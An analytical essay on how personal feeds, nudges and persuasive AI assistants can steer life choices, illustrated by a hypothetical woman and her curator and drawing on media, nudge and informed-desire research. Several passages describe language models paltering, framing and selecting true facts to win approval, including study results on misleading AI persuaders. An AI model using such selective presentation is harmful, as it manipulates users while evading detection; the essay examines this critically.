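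Effects on rarer choices are harder to detect. Suppose one person in 1,000 joins a religious order each year, and a feed raises that rate by 37%, as an inventive neighbourhood does for inventors. An experiment would need about 136,000 people in each group to detect the increase. A null result from a few thousand people would be almost no evidence against an effect of this size, even though such an effect would matter a great deal for recruitment to religious orders.

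### From a shared broadcast to a personal feed

Feeds could be more powerful than Globo because they can match the example to the viewer. In Brazil, the effect was strongest when the heroine was close to the viewer's age, but only about a third of the women in the sample had such a match in a typical year. Girls in the American study responded to female inventors but not to male ones. A network that airs two or three novelas a year can offer heroines who suit only some of its audience, whereas a feed can show each viewer someone of her own age and sex from a town like hers. A feed can also show the example in the week before a decision, and Riley's results suggest that this timing may matter a good deal.

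Other differences suggest a smaller effect. Television came to many of the Brazilian and Indian villages when people there had seen little of life elsewhere. Jensen and Oster found the largest changes where attitudes to women had been furthest from those on screen, and they cite research from Brazil suggesting that television has most influence in its first years. Ana has had a feed since childhood, so one more clip of an unfamiliar life adds less to what she knows than the first novela added in a remote village. A feed that mostly shows people what they have watched before will also rarely surprise her. Clips last only seconds, while viewers of a novela follow the same woman night after night.

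A broadcast also reaches the people around each viewer. When a Brazilian woman wanted to stop at two children, her husband, sister and mother-in-law had probably been watching the same small families on television. In the Indian villages, some attitudes changed about as much in homes without a television as in homes with one. Iversen and Palmer-Jones suggest that women without a television were watching at a neighbour's house or picking up ideas from people who had watched, although they also worry that something other than cable was changing the villages. If broadcasts influence people partly because those around them watch too, personal feeds will have less of this effect. Ana may come to admire the theatre, but her friends have been watching football and will find her new interest strange.

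It is unclear whether a matched example or a shared broadcast influences people's choices more. A matched example probably has the greatest advantage for choices a person can make alone, such as what to study. A shared broadcast may still have more influence on choices that other people have to accept or take part in, such as having children or joining a commune.

The effect of feeds, whatever its size, will be harder to measure. La Ferrara and colleagues could map who received the television signal and who didn't. No such map exists for feeds, because they reach nearly everyone and show each person something different, based partly on what that person has already clicked on. If women who see many clips of large families go on to have large families, it is probably because they already liked children, which also led the feed to show them those clips.

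Personal feeds can also have large effects that cancel out in the average. Suppose 10% of the people in Ana's town would raise a large family without the feed. The feed shows half the town cheerful households with five children and the other half tired parents. The rate rises to 13% in the first half and drops to 7% in the second, so the town's average is still 10%. An experiment that compared people with the feed to people without it would find no effect, even though the feed had changed whether 3% of the town raised a large family. Globo could not have produced this pattern so easily, because it showed the whole country much the same families. To detect the pattern, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to see more of one life and others to see more of its opposite, instead of just switching the algorithm on and off.

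### Whether the new choices were better

Whether people choose better after exposure is a separate question from whether exposure changes their choices, and none of these difficulties bears on it. The two are easy to confuse because so many of the changes in these studies sound like progress. Most readers will be glad if fewer women think a husband may beat his wife, because they already opposed wife-beating. They would have judged the opposite change to be bad, however strong the evidence that television had caused it.

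The Brazilian case is less reassuring. Women who watched novelas had fewer children, but the census data used to establish this did not include whether they were glad. They may have learned that a smaller family was possible and suited them, and they may also have been responding to the way the novelas presented small families. La Ferrara and colleagues describe a focus group in which women used photographs and drawings to portray the families they saw on television and ordinary families. The television families were small, rich and happy, while the ordinary ones were poor and unhappy, with more children. Because the small families on screen also had money, a poor woman could not learn from such programmes whether having two children instead of five would make her happier.

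Bell and colleagues estimate that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from well-off families. But they warn that society might not be better off, since the people who would become inventors may already be doing something equally useful. Patents and tax returns also can't show whether those people would be happier as inventors.

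Riley comes closest to testing whether the choices were good ones. If the film had inspired girls to stay in a kind of schooling that didn't suit them, they should have done worse than other students in the final exam two years later. They did not, but only 221 of the younger students sat that exam, too few to rule out a modest difference. Even this result shows only that the students could manage the work, and some of them might still have had better lives in a trade such as electrical work.

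Elster's test, whether a new preference survives a return to the old life, would help here. No one removed Globo from a Brazilian town to see whether women would again want larger families, and by then many would have been too old to have more children. People on X kept their new opinions after the algorithm was switched off, but they still followed accounts they had found through it, so they had not fully returned to their old feeds.

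It would also help to know whether exposure works equally well in both directions. Brazil never had a second network whose heroines had large, happy families, so nobody knows whether births would have risen where people watched it. If they would have, viewers were following the example they saw, and the fall in births is poor evidence that smaller families suited them. The women's choices would be better evidence if large families had failed to catch on despite equally attractive heroines. The same comparison is needed for Ana. If she joins the theatre after a year of seeing it at its best, her decision is good evidence that it suits her only if a year of equally flattering clips of the religious order would probably not have led her to join that instead.

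## How true facts can be selected to win approval

A year of flattering clips can be entirely true and include every way of life. Suppose Ana's curator shows her the town, the commune, the order and the theatre, tells her only true things about each, and answers whatever she asks. It still chooses which facts come up, what appears beside them, and which month she visits the farm. If its owners earn more when she stays in the town, they can use those choices to keep her there, and she may well approve of the result.

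### A biased test that Ana understands

*Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow, shows that a perfectly rational person can be swayed even when she knows that someone is trying to sway her. In their example, a prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must report every result to the judge. The judge starts with a 30% probability that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if it reaches 50%. With the right investigation, the prosecutor gets a conviction 60% of the time, although the judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty.

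Ana can take the judge's place. Based on what she knows, the town has a 30% chance of being the best life for her, and she will stay if that chance reaches 50%. If the curator tells her nothing, she leaves. If it lets her learn the whole truth, she stays 30% of the time. But the curator can offer her a test, such as a fortnight on the farm in February, and promise to report honestly whether her result is "stay" or "leave". The result is "stay" whenever the town is best for her. It is also "stay" in 3/7 of the other cases, because many people who would thrive on the farm dislike it in February.

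Of 1,000 people in Ana's position, the town is best for 300, and all of them get the result "stay". Of the other 700, 300 get "stay" and 400 get "leave". The town is therefore best for half of the 600 people who get "stay", which is just enough to keep them there. Ana knows that the test favours the town and allows for this, but she still stays 60% of the time.

The test doesn't make her more likely to choose correctly. If she had ignored all advice and left, she would have been right 70% of the time. With the test, all 400 people who leave and 300 of the 600 who stay choose correctly, which is also 70%.

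Ana's good sense limits how often the curator can get her to stay. The maximum is her starting probability divided by the probability at which she stays, here 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If she had started at 10%, the maximum would have been 20%. If she had started at 50% or more, the curator would have done best to tell her nothing, since she would have stayed anyway. A curator of this kind therefore has a reason to inform people who are thinking of leaving, but not those who are already content.

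Her decision is also still some evidence of whether the town is best for her. An observer who learns that she stayed should raise the probability that it is from 30% to 50%. If she leaves, the town is certainly not best for her, because the test never gives the result "leave" to someone who belongs there. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that when the curator has chosen the best test for its purposes, a person who takes the action the curator least wants is certain that it is right for her.

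### Broken promises and second opinions

The result depends on the curator's promise to follow a rule set in advance. If it could decide what to tell Ana after seeing how her fortnight went, it would always say "stay", and she would learn to ignore it. Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples in which such promises are believable, including drug trials that companies must register in advance and schools that fix their grading policy before exams. A feed's software also follows a rule set in advance, but Ana usually can't read the rule, and the company can change it overnight.

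The promise doesn't have to be perfect. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies cases where someone sometimes secretly replaces a sender's official report with a message that suits the sender. Suppose the town's owners override Ana's test in 10% of cases and always say "stay" when they do. The curator can compensate by making the test slightly stricter, and Ana will still stay 60% of the time. This works until the owners override more than 3/7 of the tests. Beyond that, "stay" is too weak a signal to keep her even if the test is otherwise completely honest, and the curator loses all its influence.

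Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other way of communicating would get a curator better results with a rational person who starts with the same beliefs. That limit applies only to people who know how the curator works. If Ana assumes that the test is fair, the curator can give everyone the result "stay", and she will stay every time.

The model also assumes that Ana has no other source. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that an unexpected witness could upset the prosecutor's plan. Suppose Ana has a cousin who has lived in all four places and whose advice about whether to stay is right 80% of the time. If the curator keeps its old test, she will stay only when both the test and the cousin favour staying, which happens 30% of the time. The curator can do better with a new test. A sixth of the time, its result is so favourable to the town that she stays whatever the cousin says, and otherwise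 she follows the cousin. She then stays about 43% of the time, the most the curator can now achieve, and chooses correctly 80% of the time, as often as if she had listened to the cousin alone.

A rival curator who wants Ana to leave the commune would help her more. Whenever she is unsure but inclined to stay, the commune's curator gains by offering her another test, and whenever she is unsure but inclined to leave, the town's curator does. If both could run any test they liked, the contest would end only when she knew which life was best. A second curator with the same interest as the first would not protect her this way, so two feeds that both earn more if she stays at home with her phone would be no better for her than one.

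### One bad month at the commune

Ana's own experience can mislead her in a similar way, even if nobody arranged it. Suppose a month at the commune is equally likely to be worth +3 or −2 to her, while a month in the town is worth 0. The commune is better by an average of half a point a month. If she tries it for one month and goes home for good if that month is bad, she has a 50% chance of rejecting it.

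A person who gives up on whatever goes badly at first never collects the evidence that would correct her. The same thing happens when a feed drops a clip after a few showings. Denrell and March (2001) call this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They explored the possibility that people avoid risky and unfamiliar options because of how they learn, rather than because they have cautious characters, as is usually assumed. Denrell shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even if people only try the disappointing option less often instead of avoiding it altogether.

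A second month would help. If Ana commits to staying two months and then adds up the results, she rejects the commune only if both were bad, which happens a quarter of the time. A third month would undo this improvement, because two bad months and one good one add up to −1, so she would again reject the commune half the time. The error becomes rare only if she stays much longer. After a hundred months it would be about 2%, but that is more than eight years, which is too long for a trial.

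Ana keeps living in the town after a bad month, so her opinion of it settles near the truth. She never put her present life through the short trial that every alternative has to pass.

A curator who wanted her to stay in the town could schedule her trial of the commune for November. If 80% of first visits in November go badly, she would have an 80% chance of rejecting the commune after one visit, and still a 64% chance after two if both were in November. Everything she experienced would be real, and because she had lived in both places, she would come close to meeting Mill's standard for a competent judge. If the curator also sent all her neighbours in November, four out of five would prefer the town, and Mill's majority rule would wrongly favour it.

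### Four ways to arrange the same options

A perfectly rational Ana would see through a change of wording, but real people often don't. Framing is the presentation of the same facts in a way that changes how people judge them. If Ana asks about the religious order, an assistant could say that 40 of every 100 people who join leave within ten years, or that 60 are still there after ten years. The first version makes her think about failed vocations and the second about contented monks. (Whether any description is free of framing is a harder question.)

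*JANUS* (2026) evaluates how language models distort accurate facts to serve a goal. It draws on research into framing and into paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. For example, Ana might ask whether people at the commune are happy, and the assistant might reply that eleven of them left last spring. If it omits that they left to found a second commune because the first was full, she will probably assume that they were miserable.

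A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Suppose Ana's lease in the town renews itself each January, while a place at the commune requires a form, a deposit and an interview by the end of November. She knows about both and is free to choose either, but if she is too busy to apply by then, she will stay in the town another year. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) cites a comparison of European countries in which registration as an organ donor was nearly 60 percentage points higher where the law presumed consent. The effect may be smaller for Ana, because many people give little thought to their donor status, while she notices every day where she lives. A default also explains why she is still in the town, but not why she would approve of being there.

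A decoy is an option added to make another look better. Suppose Ana scores her own town 9 for comfort and 4 for company, and the commune 4 for comfort and 9 for company, and cannot decide between them. The curator adds a second leisure town, which scores 7 for comfort and 3 for company. She has no reason to choose it, but it makes her own town look better, because her town beats it in both respects while the commune beats it only on company. If she decides to stay because of this, an observer could expose the decoy by removing it and asking her again.

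Unrepresentative examples are easy to find. Suppose the commune has 200 members, and 10% of them regret joining. The curator could interview those 20 people and show one clip every fortnight for nine months. Each of them is sincere, and some may be eloquent. After watching all 20, Ana would find it hard to believe that nine in ten members are glad they came. Even if she suspected that the curator had picked the interviews, she could not tell how far to discount them without knowing how many members it had passed over. For the town, the curator can interview only the happiest residents.

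*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which language models and humans tried to persuade people to choose particular answers, some of them wrong. The models made false statements in 51% of conversations and true but misleading ones in 37%. Persuaders made misleading statements without also making false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. But nobody had told the persuaders to avoid false statements, as a company worried about lawsuits might. Human and AI judges also agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other feature of the conversations, so a curator who avoided false statements would be harder to catch.

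### How strong nudges are

Framing and defaults are nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges, with over two million participants, and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, later corrected to 0.43. An effect of that size would move an average person past about two-thirds of people who had not been nudged. Defaults had an effect of 0.62. Mertens and colleagues estimated that about 15% of nudges backfire.

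The average effect reported for nudges is probably much too high, because researchers and journals publish successes more readily than failures. Mertens and colleagues found signs of this bias but reported the uncorrected average as their main result. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how many results are missing.

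| Kind of nudge | Before correction | After correction | Plausible range after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| Information, including reframing | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| Structure, including defaults and the range of options | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.43 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.07 |

The title slightly overstates the result. For all nudges together, the data fit an average effect of zero about as well as one above zero, so the question is open. Clearer evidence on nudges that change only how an option is described suggests that their average effect is close to zero. Nudges that change the structure of the choice may still work. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, obtained averages between −0.01 and 0.08 with three other corrections,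 but they also name defaults as a possible exception. These results roughly fit the finding that reordering a full catalogue of films hardly affected how unusual or varied people's choices were.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the low averages depend on correction methods that assume the true effects form a symmetrical bell curve. If the curve's centre is near zero, there must be almost as many negative effects as positive ones. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, the methods treat the missing negative ones as unpublished. But the same published results could also occur if few nudges backfire, most do very little and a minority work well. Replication Index's corrected average for effects in the intended direction alone is 0.37, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60.

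The published studies cannot settle this, because the dispute is about results that nobody published. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) is more informative because it covers every trial run by two of the largest government nudge units in the United States, whether or not the trial worked. Across these 126 trials, which covered 23 million people, nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points. In a sample of trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

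A typical nudge has a small effect, but a curator can try many and keep the ones that work. According to Replication Index, the model used by Maier and colleagues implies that true effects vary with a standard deviation of about 0.3. If different presentations of Ana's choice varied that much around an average of 0.04, the best of 20 would have an effect of about 0.6 on average. A curator would probably achieve less than this, because it would sometimes mistake a lucky result for a good presentation. Szaszi and colleagues add that much of the apparent variation may come from publication bias, and some of it must reflect differences between kinds of choice, such as lunches and pensions. Still, the average over all nudges is a poor guide to what a system that runs thousands of tests could achieve.

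*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review of research on self-regulation, reports that telling people about a nudge doesn't seem to weaken it, so a notice explaining how Ana's curator works might not protect her. But the review also reports that a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option it favours. It should therefore be easier for a curator to keep Ana in a town she likes than to move her to a commune she has never wanted to join.

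### Nine minutes of facts

Conversation with a language model changes people's opinions more than most nudges change their behaviour. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports three experiments by several universities and the AI Security Institute (AISI). 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In an average version of the experiment, they raised people's agreement with the position by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would raise agreement by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

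Of the eight strategies tested, instructing the models to provide facts and evidence was the most persuasive. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Telling stories helped less, and appealing to people's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

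Falsehood doesn't seem to have made the models persuasive, although the most persuasive versions made more inaccurate claims. One version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when told to concentrate on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. But when the researchers told another model to make facts up, it did not become more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked no better than accurate ones after controlling for the total number of claims. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model trying to produce more and more facts may run out of reliable ones. If so, a curator with enough true facts about the town would have little need for false ones.

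The psychologist Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that this persuasiveness is good. The argument has some merit, since people who respond to facts can also be corrected with facts. But each model in these experiments argued for only one side. A person who heard 25 true claims for the town and none for the commune would be wrong to treat them as a fair sample. She would be in the same position as Ana after the 20 interviews. The cousin, or a second model arguing for the commune, could correct the imbalance, but only if Ana consulted them.

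Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that their participants were paid. Without pay, few people might spend nine minutes arguing with a machine about policy, though many more already ask assistants about their own careers and relationships. Opinions on transport or taxation may also be easier to change than a decision about where to live, because most people have thought less about them and have less at stake.

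### From one choice to twenty years

Ana's curator may influence her every day for decades, not just in one nudge or one conversation. None of these experiments shows what effect that would have.

Suppose 10% of the town's residents would leave each year without a curator, so that 12% would remain after 20 years. If a curator lowers the yearly rate by 1.4 percentage points, the average effect in the government trials, 17% will remain. If it lowers the rate by 8.7 points, the average in the academic journals, 77% will. The dispute over the size of the effect may therefore seem technical when the nudge is a single letter, but it matters a great deal when the nudge is repeated every year. In *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025) put the average effect at only 0.063 standard deviations after correction, but they similarly note that small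 effects can add up if they are sustained.

The long-term effect of persuasion is just as hard to project. In the first of the AISI experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Suppose a conversation raises Ana's opinion of the town by 9 points, 40% of this is left after a month, and she has one such conversation every month for a year. If the remainder keeps shrinking at the same rate, her opinion will level off about 15 points higher. If the remainder is permanent and each conversation has its full effect, her opinion will be almost 49 points higher after the twelfth. If the later conversations only repeat the arguments of the first, it may never rise by much more than 9 points. The researchers followed up only once, after a month, so their data are consistent with all three outcomes.

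A long-term curator could have less influence than the experiments suggest. Ana might learn to distrust a source that always ends up praising the town. She also lives there, so no selection of facts will easily convince her that the meals are good if they aren't. But she can't check the commune, the order or the theatre this way, and a curator can keep her in the town by lowering her opinion of those. The curator would also learn from her responses and have years of records, including which arguments had worked on her before. The finding that tailoring adds less than a point comes from models that were given a person's initial opinion, her reasons for it and at most a few facts such as age and party.

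The nudge trials also recorded what people did, and the AISI experiments recorded whether they agreed with statements about policy, but no one asked the participants whether they were glad to live as they did. A default could keep Ana in the town without making her approve of it, and she might resent every January. She might also come to approve of it later, after making friends there and forgetting the commune, much as people in the British advice trial spoke well of whatever advice they had followed. In that case, the curator would have needed to influence only her decision to stay, because her approval would have come from living there.

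## Whether a way of life can be presented neutrally

Calling Ana's view of the commune slanted seems to assume that she could have had a neutral one. A defender of her curator might deny this. Film of the farm in November favours the town, and film of the harvest favours the commune. If she sees both, the one she remembers determines which side is favoured. If every presentation favours something, the defender says, then calling one "slanted" only means that the speaker would have picked other clips.

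The obvious reply is that a fair presentation is a complete one. Several philosophers have based theories of a person's good on a similar idea, and the problems they met show how much of the defender's point is right.

### Wanting with all the facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing a desire by confronting it with the relevant facts. The person brings the facts to mind repeatedly, at suitable moments and in an "ideally vivid" way, and the desire is rational if it survives. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt wanted only facts and logic to influence the result, so he excluded anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. Ana could not, for example, hear about the theatre from a famous actor, or consider the religious order while relaxed from a massage.

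Peter Railton treats the informed self as an adviser. He holds that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he looked at his actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives an example of why the adviser is needed. The informed self of a labourer with little education has learned mathematics and would love to tackle a hard problem. That wish doesn't show what would make the labourer's life good, but the informed self could still work out what to want for him.

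*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) traces these full-information accounts back to Mill's competent judges. The later accounts ask what Ana herself would want if she knew as much as such judges do. Sobel trusts informed desires because a desire based on a false picture is not really for the thing as it is. If Ana longs to join the theatre because she thinks the actors sleep in hotels, when they actually sleep in the van, her desire is for a theatre whose actors sleep in hotels, not for this one.

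These theories of what is good for a person also suggest a definition of slant. A presentation would be slanted if it moved Ana away from what she would want with full information. This definition would answer the defender if full information led Ana to a single conclusion.

### The same facts in different forms

In *Brandt's Definition of Good* (1988), the philosopher J. David Velleman argued that the same facts can be represented in many ways, that these representations affect desire differently, and that requiring full information does not determine which one to use.

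Suppose the members of the religious order get up at five, work until noon and spend four hours a day in silence. Ana could learn this from a timetable, a film or a nun's diary. The timetable might put her off and the diary might attract her, even if both contained the same facts. More facts would not settle which reaction to trust, because each new fact would also have to reach her in some form.

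Brandt answers that the form should be ideally vivid, but vividness may itself affect what people want. Miyazono discusses the philosopher Neil Sinhababu's claim that a desire's effects grow in proportion to how vividly a person pictures the things she associates with its object. Suppose Ana's desire for comfort has a strength of 5 and her desire for company a strength of 4, and that the town offers only comfort and the commune only company. If she pictures both equally vividly, she favors the town by 5 to 4. If a film makes company one and a half times as vivid as comfort, she favors the commune by 6 to 5. Presenting the two equally vividly would require comparing a picture of a hot bath with a picture of forty people singing at supper, and there is no unit for measuring vividness.

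Vividness may not be a single quantity that can be equalised. Langkau's *Two Kinds of Imaginative Vividness* distinguishes vivid mental images from vivid imaginative experiences. Photographs might give Ana a sharp image of the order's chapel but no sense of living there, while a novel about a nun might do the reverse.

Showing Ana every fact in every form would not help either. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, quotes Velleman's objection that no actual person can know everything. Someone would have to alter Ana's mind before she could take it all in, and many different alterations would work. With all the facts and far more patience, she might come to want the religious order, but with the same facts and a far better memory instead, she might find it boring within a week.

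How much this matters depends on how strongly people respond to the way a fact is presented. Nudges that only reword information seem to have little effect on average, so many of Ana's preferences would probably stay the same if the wording changed. But giving someone a novel instead of a timetable is a much bigger change than rewording a letter.

Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, avoids the problem by dropping the informed self and defining a person's good as getting what she actually desires. Nobody would then need a neutral presentation to find out what was good for Ana. But a curator that talked her out of wanting the commune would also make the commune worse for her, which gives the curator even more power than before.

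### Living each life in turn

Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, and Connie Rosati argued in the 1990s that even an imaginary observer who could live each of the lives Ana is comparing, instead of relying on descriptions, would not get a neutral comparison.

One kind of observer lives the lives one after another and remembers the earlier ones. In Campbell's example, an observer samples many lives that all include the year 1963, but news of President Kennedy's assassination can shock her only in the first. Sobel makes the same point with first kisses. Someone who has already had several kisses cannot find out what another would have been like as her first. Another philosopher, Don Loeb, adds that repetition might leave the observer bored or bitter.

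Ana's verdict could depend entirely on which life she lived first. Suppose she spends ten years in the town and ten in the commune, and gives the first life 7 out of 10. If the town comes first, she arrives at the commune used to hot baths and free afternoons, and gives it 4. If the commune comes first, she arrives in the town used to being needed, finds the games pointless, and gives the town 4. Either way, she remembers both lives and prefers the first by three points. A curator could decide the result by choosing the order, without telling her anything about either place.

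Subtracting the effect of the sequence to correct for this might also remove what a person has learned. The Ana who finds the games pointless after ten years on a farm may have noticed something true about them, much as Elster's farm labourer might learn what city life is like. Her scores don't show how much she has learned and how much she has merely got used to farm life.

The other kind of observer loses her memory before each life, so she meets each one fresh. If the memories never come back, she cannot compare the lives. She could record a score for each life, but a 7 from someone who has known only the town may not mean the same as a 7 from someone who has known only the commune. Campbell therefore supposes that the memories do come back, as they would for a dreamer who takes each dream for reality and then wakes up and remembers them all.

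Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, explains its objection to the idea of an adviser who fully appreciates two ways of life and prefers one. Choosing liquorice ice cream over peach doesn't give anyone new tastes, but a person deciding whether to live attentively among others or stay obtuse about their feelings is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own from which to prefer either. Norlin points out that Rosati doesn't prove such an adviser impossible, but only shows that trying to imagine her leads to difficult problems.

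The adviser could instead have Ana's present personality. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati by counting a person's ideals among her motivations. An Ana who admires devotion without feeling any would then not automatically favour the town. This makes the adviser less biased towards Ana's current habits, but Ana got some of her ideals from the clips her curator picked, and the adviser would inherit those too.

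Campbell's own solution is to ask a narrower question, which is which life felt better from the inside. Any two observers who had dreamed the same lives should then agree, because how good each moment felt was a fact about that moment. This may well work, but it answers a different question. Campbell accepts that the most satisfying life open to someone might be that of a serial killer, and that the observer might not want it for them. The measure also favours some lives over others. It gives a leisure town, which exists to provide pleasant feelings, an advantage over a religious order, which may teach that such feelings matter very little, even before anyone has described either place.

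### Settling for a rough ranking

People compare lives every day without a perfect observer, and perhaps a less ambitious standard is enough. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, treats complete information as an untenable extreme. He defends relying on preferences that people can form from accurate information and considered judgement, even if those preferences are partly inconsistent and less than fully informed. Norlin similarly suggests that "full" information could mean all that a person is capable of knowing. By such a standard, Ana's preferences would probably leave some pairs of lives unranked.

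A case in Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* challenges this reply. Someone knows that she will prefer being single if she marries, and being married if she stays single. Suppose Ana would similarly prefer the commune if she lived in the town, and the town if she lived in the commune. A rough ranking has to leave those two lives unranked against each other. But she might still rank the other five pairs among her four lives the same way wherever she lived. If she always ranked the theatre last, a curator that steered her into the theatre would have served her badly by any standard she would ever hold. This would not be true of a curator that steered her from the commune to the town, although it might have wronged her in other ways.

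Filling the gaps is risky. Campbell would have his observer compare lives in pairs, give a life two points for each win and one for each rough tie, and rank the lives by total score. Suppose Ana cannot decide between her town and the commune, and the curator adds the slightly worse leisure town used earlier as a decoy. She clearly prefers her town to the decoy but can't decide between the decoy and the commune. Her town now leads with three points, while the commune has two and the decoy one.

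Campbell can defend this result because he assumes every life has a place on one scale of satisfaction. If so, the win over the decoy is evidence that the town stands slightly higher than the commune. If no such scale exists, the curator has broken the tie just by adding the decoy to the list, even if the decoy has no effect on Ana. It would be safer to leave the town and the commune tied.

### Asking for the same verdict many times

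Another standard is to count a verdict only if Ana would reach it under many fair presentations. Suppose she could learn about the commune and its rivals in winter or summer, through films or diaries, and with the commune first or last, which makes eight presentations. If she would prefer the commune to the theatre in all eight, her preference doesn't depend on the season, medium or order. If she would prefer the town to the commune in five and the commune in three, her preference depends partly on the presentation. She can't learn about the same lives for the first time eight times, but randomly assigning different presentations to different people could approximate the test.

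The curator's defender will ask who decides which presentations are fair, since the standard is worthless if the judges admit only those that produce the verdict they want. Sobel has a good answer in his account of how to find out which ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would have the person cleanse their palate between flavours, make sure they were equally hungry each time, and vary the order. The tester could also run the test double-blind, so that nobody steered the result towards a favourite. Each of these rules can be justified without mentioning which flavour ought to win.

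David Enoch had compared idealising a person's desires to charging the battery in a watch. Charging it makes sense only because there is a correct time for the watch to track. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be right. Enoch concluded that people who think a person's desires determine what is good for her have no reason to prefer informed desires to the ones she has. Sobel replied that there is something independent to get right, namely what each life would be like. By this test, a trial of the commune held only in November or only in June is unfair because Ana would learn about only one month in twelve, even though the June trial probably helps the commune.

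The standard works badly when someone was influenced before seeing the presentations. Sennett complains that the desires of a compulsive eater who fully understands the dangers and still wants to eat would pass Brandt's test. Brandt accepted that a desire counts as rational if someone learned it so firmly in childhood that no facts can dislodge it. If twenty years of feeds had left Ana unable to warm to any life without sport, she would favour the town under all eight presentations because of the feeds. So a verdict may be suspect even if it stays the same across presentations.

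It also does badly with a way of life whose appeal depends on not having seen the others. A woman in a remote village may keep her grandmother's customs contentedly, partly because it has never occurred to her that anyone could live differently. Every presentation that lets Ana compare the village with other lives leaves this contentment out. All eight might go against the village because they share that fault, and adding more presentations of the same kind would not fix it.

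This matters less for Ana's own choice than it seems to. She has already seen other ways of life, so she can no longer have the village woman's contentment, and the presentations are right to omit it. The omission matters a great deal to whoever decides what the village children will see. Comparing the children's verdicts after they have seen other ways of life cannot settle that question, because by then they will already have lost what the villagers hoped to protect.

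### Descriptions by the people who live there

Perhaps no single format has to suit every way of life, if the people living each one can describe it themselves. Members of a commune or nuns in a religious order know things that a curator would miss, and they can explain what they value in their own terms.

Ana still hears their descriptions as an outsider. According to an essay in Commonweal, a person considering a religious vocation sees everything she learns about it "from the outside", without the commitment of those who have made the choice. What insiders say may also depend on values she does not share. Shemmer imagines a person's informed self undergoing a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require. The informed self then wants the actual person to convert, although it may be unreasonable for the actual person to do so. Shemmer suggests limiting such advice to cases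 where someone the person reasonably trusts could, at least in principle, see the justification for it. A nun's claim that most newcomers stop missing their phones within a year easily passes this test, but a claim that Ana will understand only after taking her vows may fail it, even if it is true.

Letting groups describe themselves also favors those that do it well. The theatre's members perform for a living, while the religious order keeps silence for part of the day, so a comparison that gave them equal time would partly reflect showmanship. Members' accounts also omit the views of people who left, who know the life too. The woman in the village cannot explain what is good about never having imagined an alternative until she has imagined one. Ana should see insiders' accounts, but someone else still has to decide how many and what appears beside them.

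### Better and worse presentations

The curator's defender is probably right that no presentation is neutral between all ways of life. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* points out that even Brandt's procedure, which bans evaluative language, ranks thinking above intuition and emotion, and self-scrutiny above spontaneous self-expression. The theatre company might well object to that ranking. The chapter still finds the procedure unobjectionable, because people cannot reason with one another without this degree of commitment to those values.

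Even if no presentation is neutral, some are better than others. Ana's curator could interview the 20 members of the commune who regret joining, or 20 members chosen at random from all 200. After watching the first set, Ana might guess that half the members regret joining, when the true figure is 10%. After the second, she would typically have heard from about two unhappy members, and her guess would be roughly right. The second set isn't neutral, since someone still chose the questions and the lighting, and chose interviews over diaries. But it is better because it corrects her mistake about how many members regret joining without introducing another, and an observer can see this without knowing which life would suit Ana.

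The word "slanted" can therefore mark a real distinction. A presentation is slanted towards the town if it leaves Ana with mistaken beliefs that favour the town, and the curator could have corrected them without causing equally serious ones. Interviewing only the regretful members and holding every trial visit in November are both slanted in this sense.

Some pairs of presentations can't be compared in this way. A film and a diary might both give Ana accurate expectations of a year at the commune, but she might choose the town after the film and the commune after the diary. There may then be no fact about which one misled her. A curator that showed her the film could fairly say that the diary would have been no more neutral, but it could not defend the 20 interviews this way.

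## When an endorsement counts as manufactured

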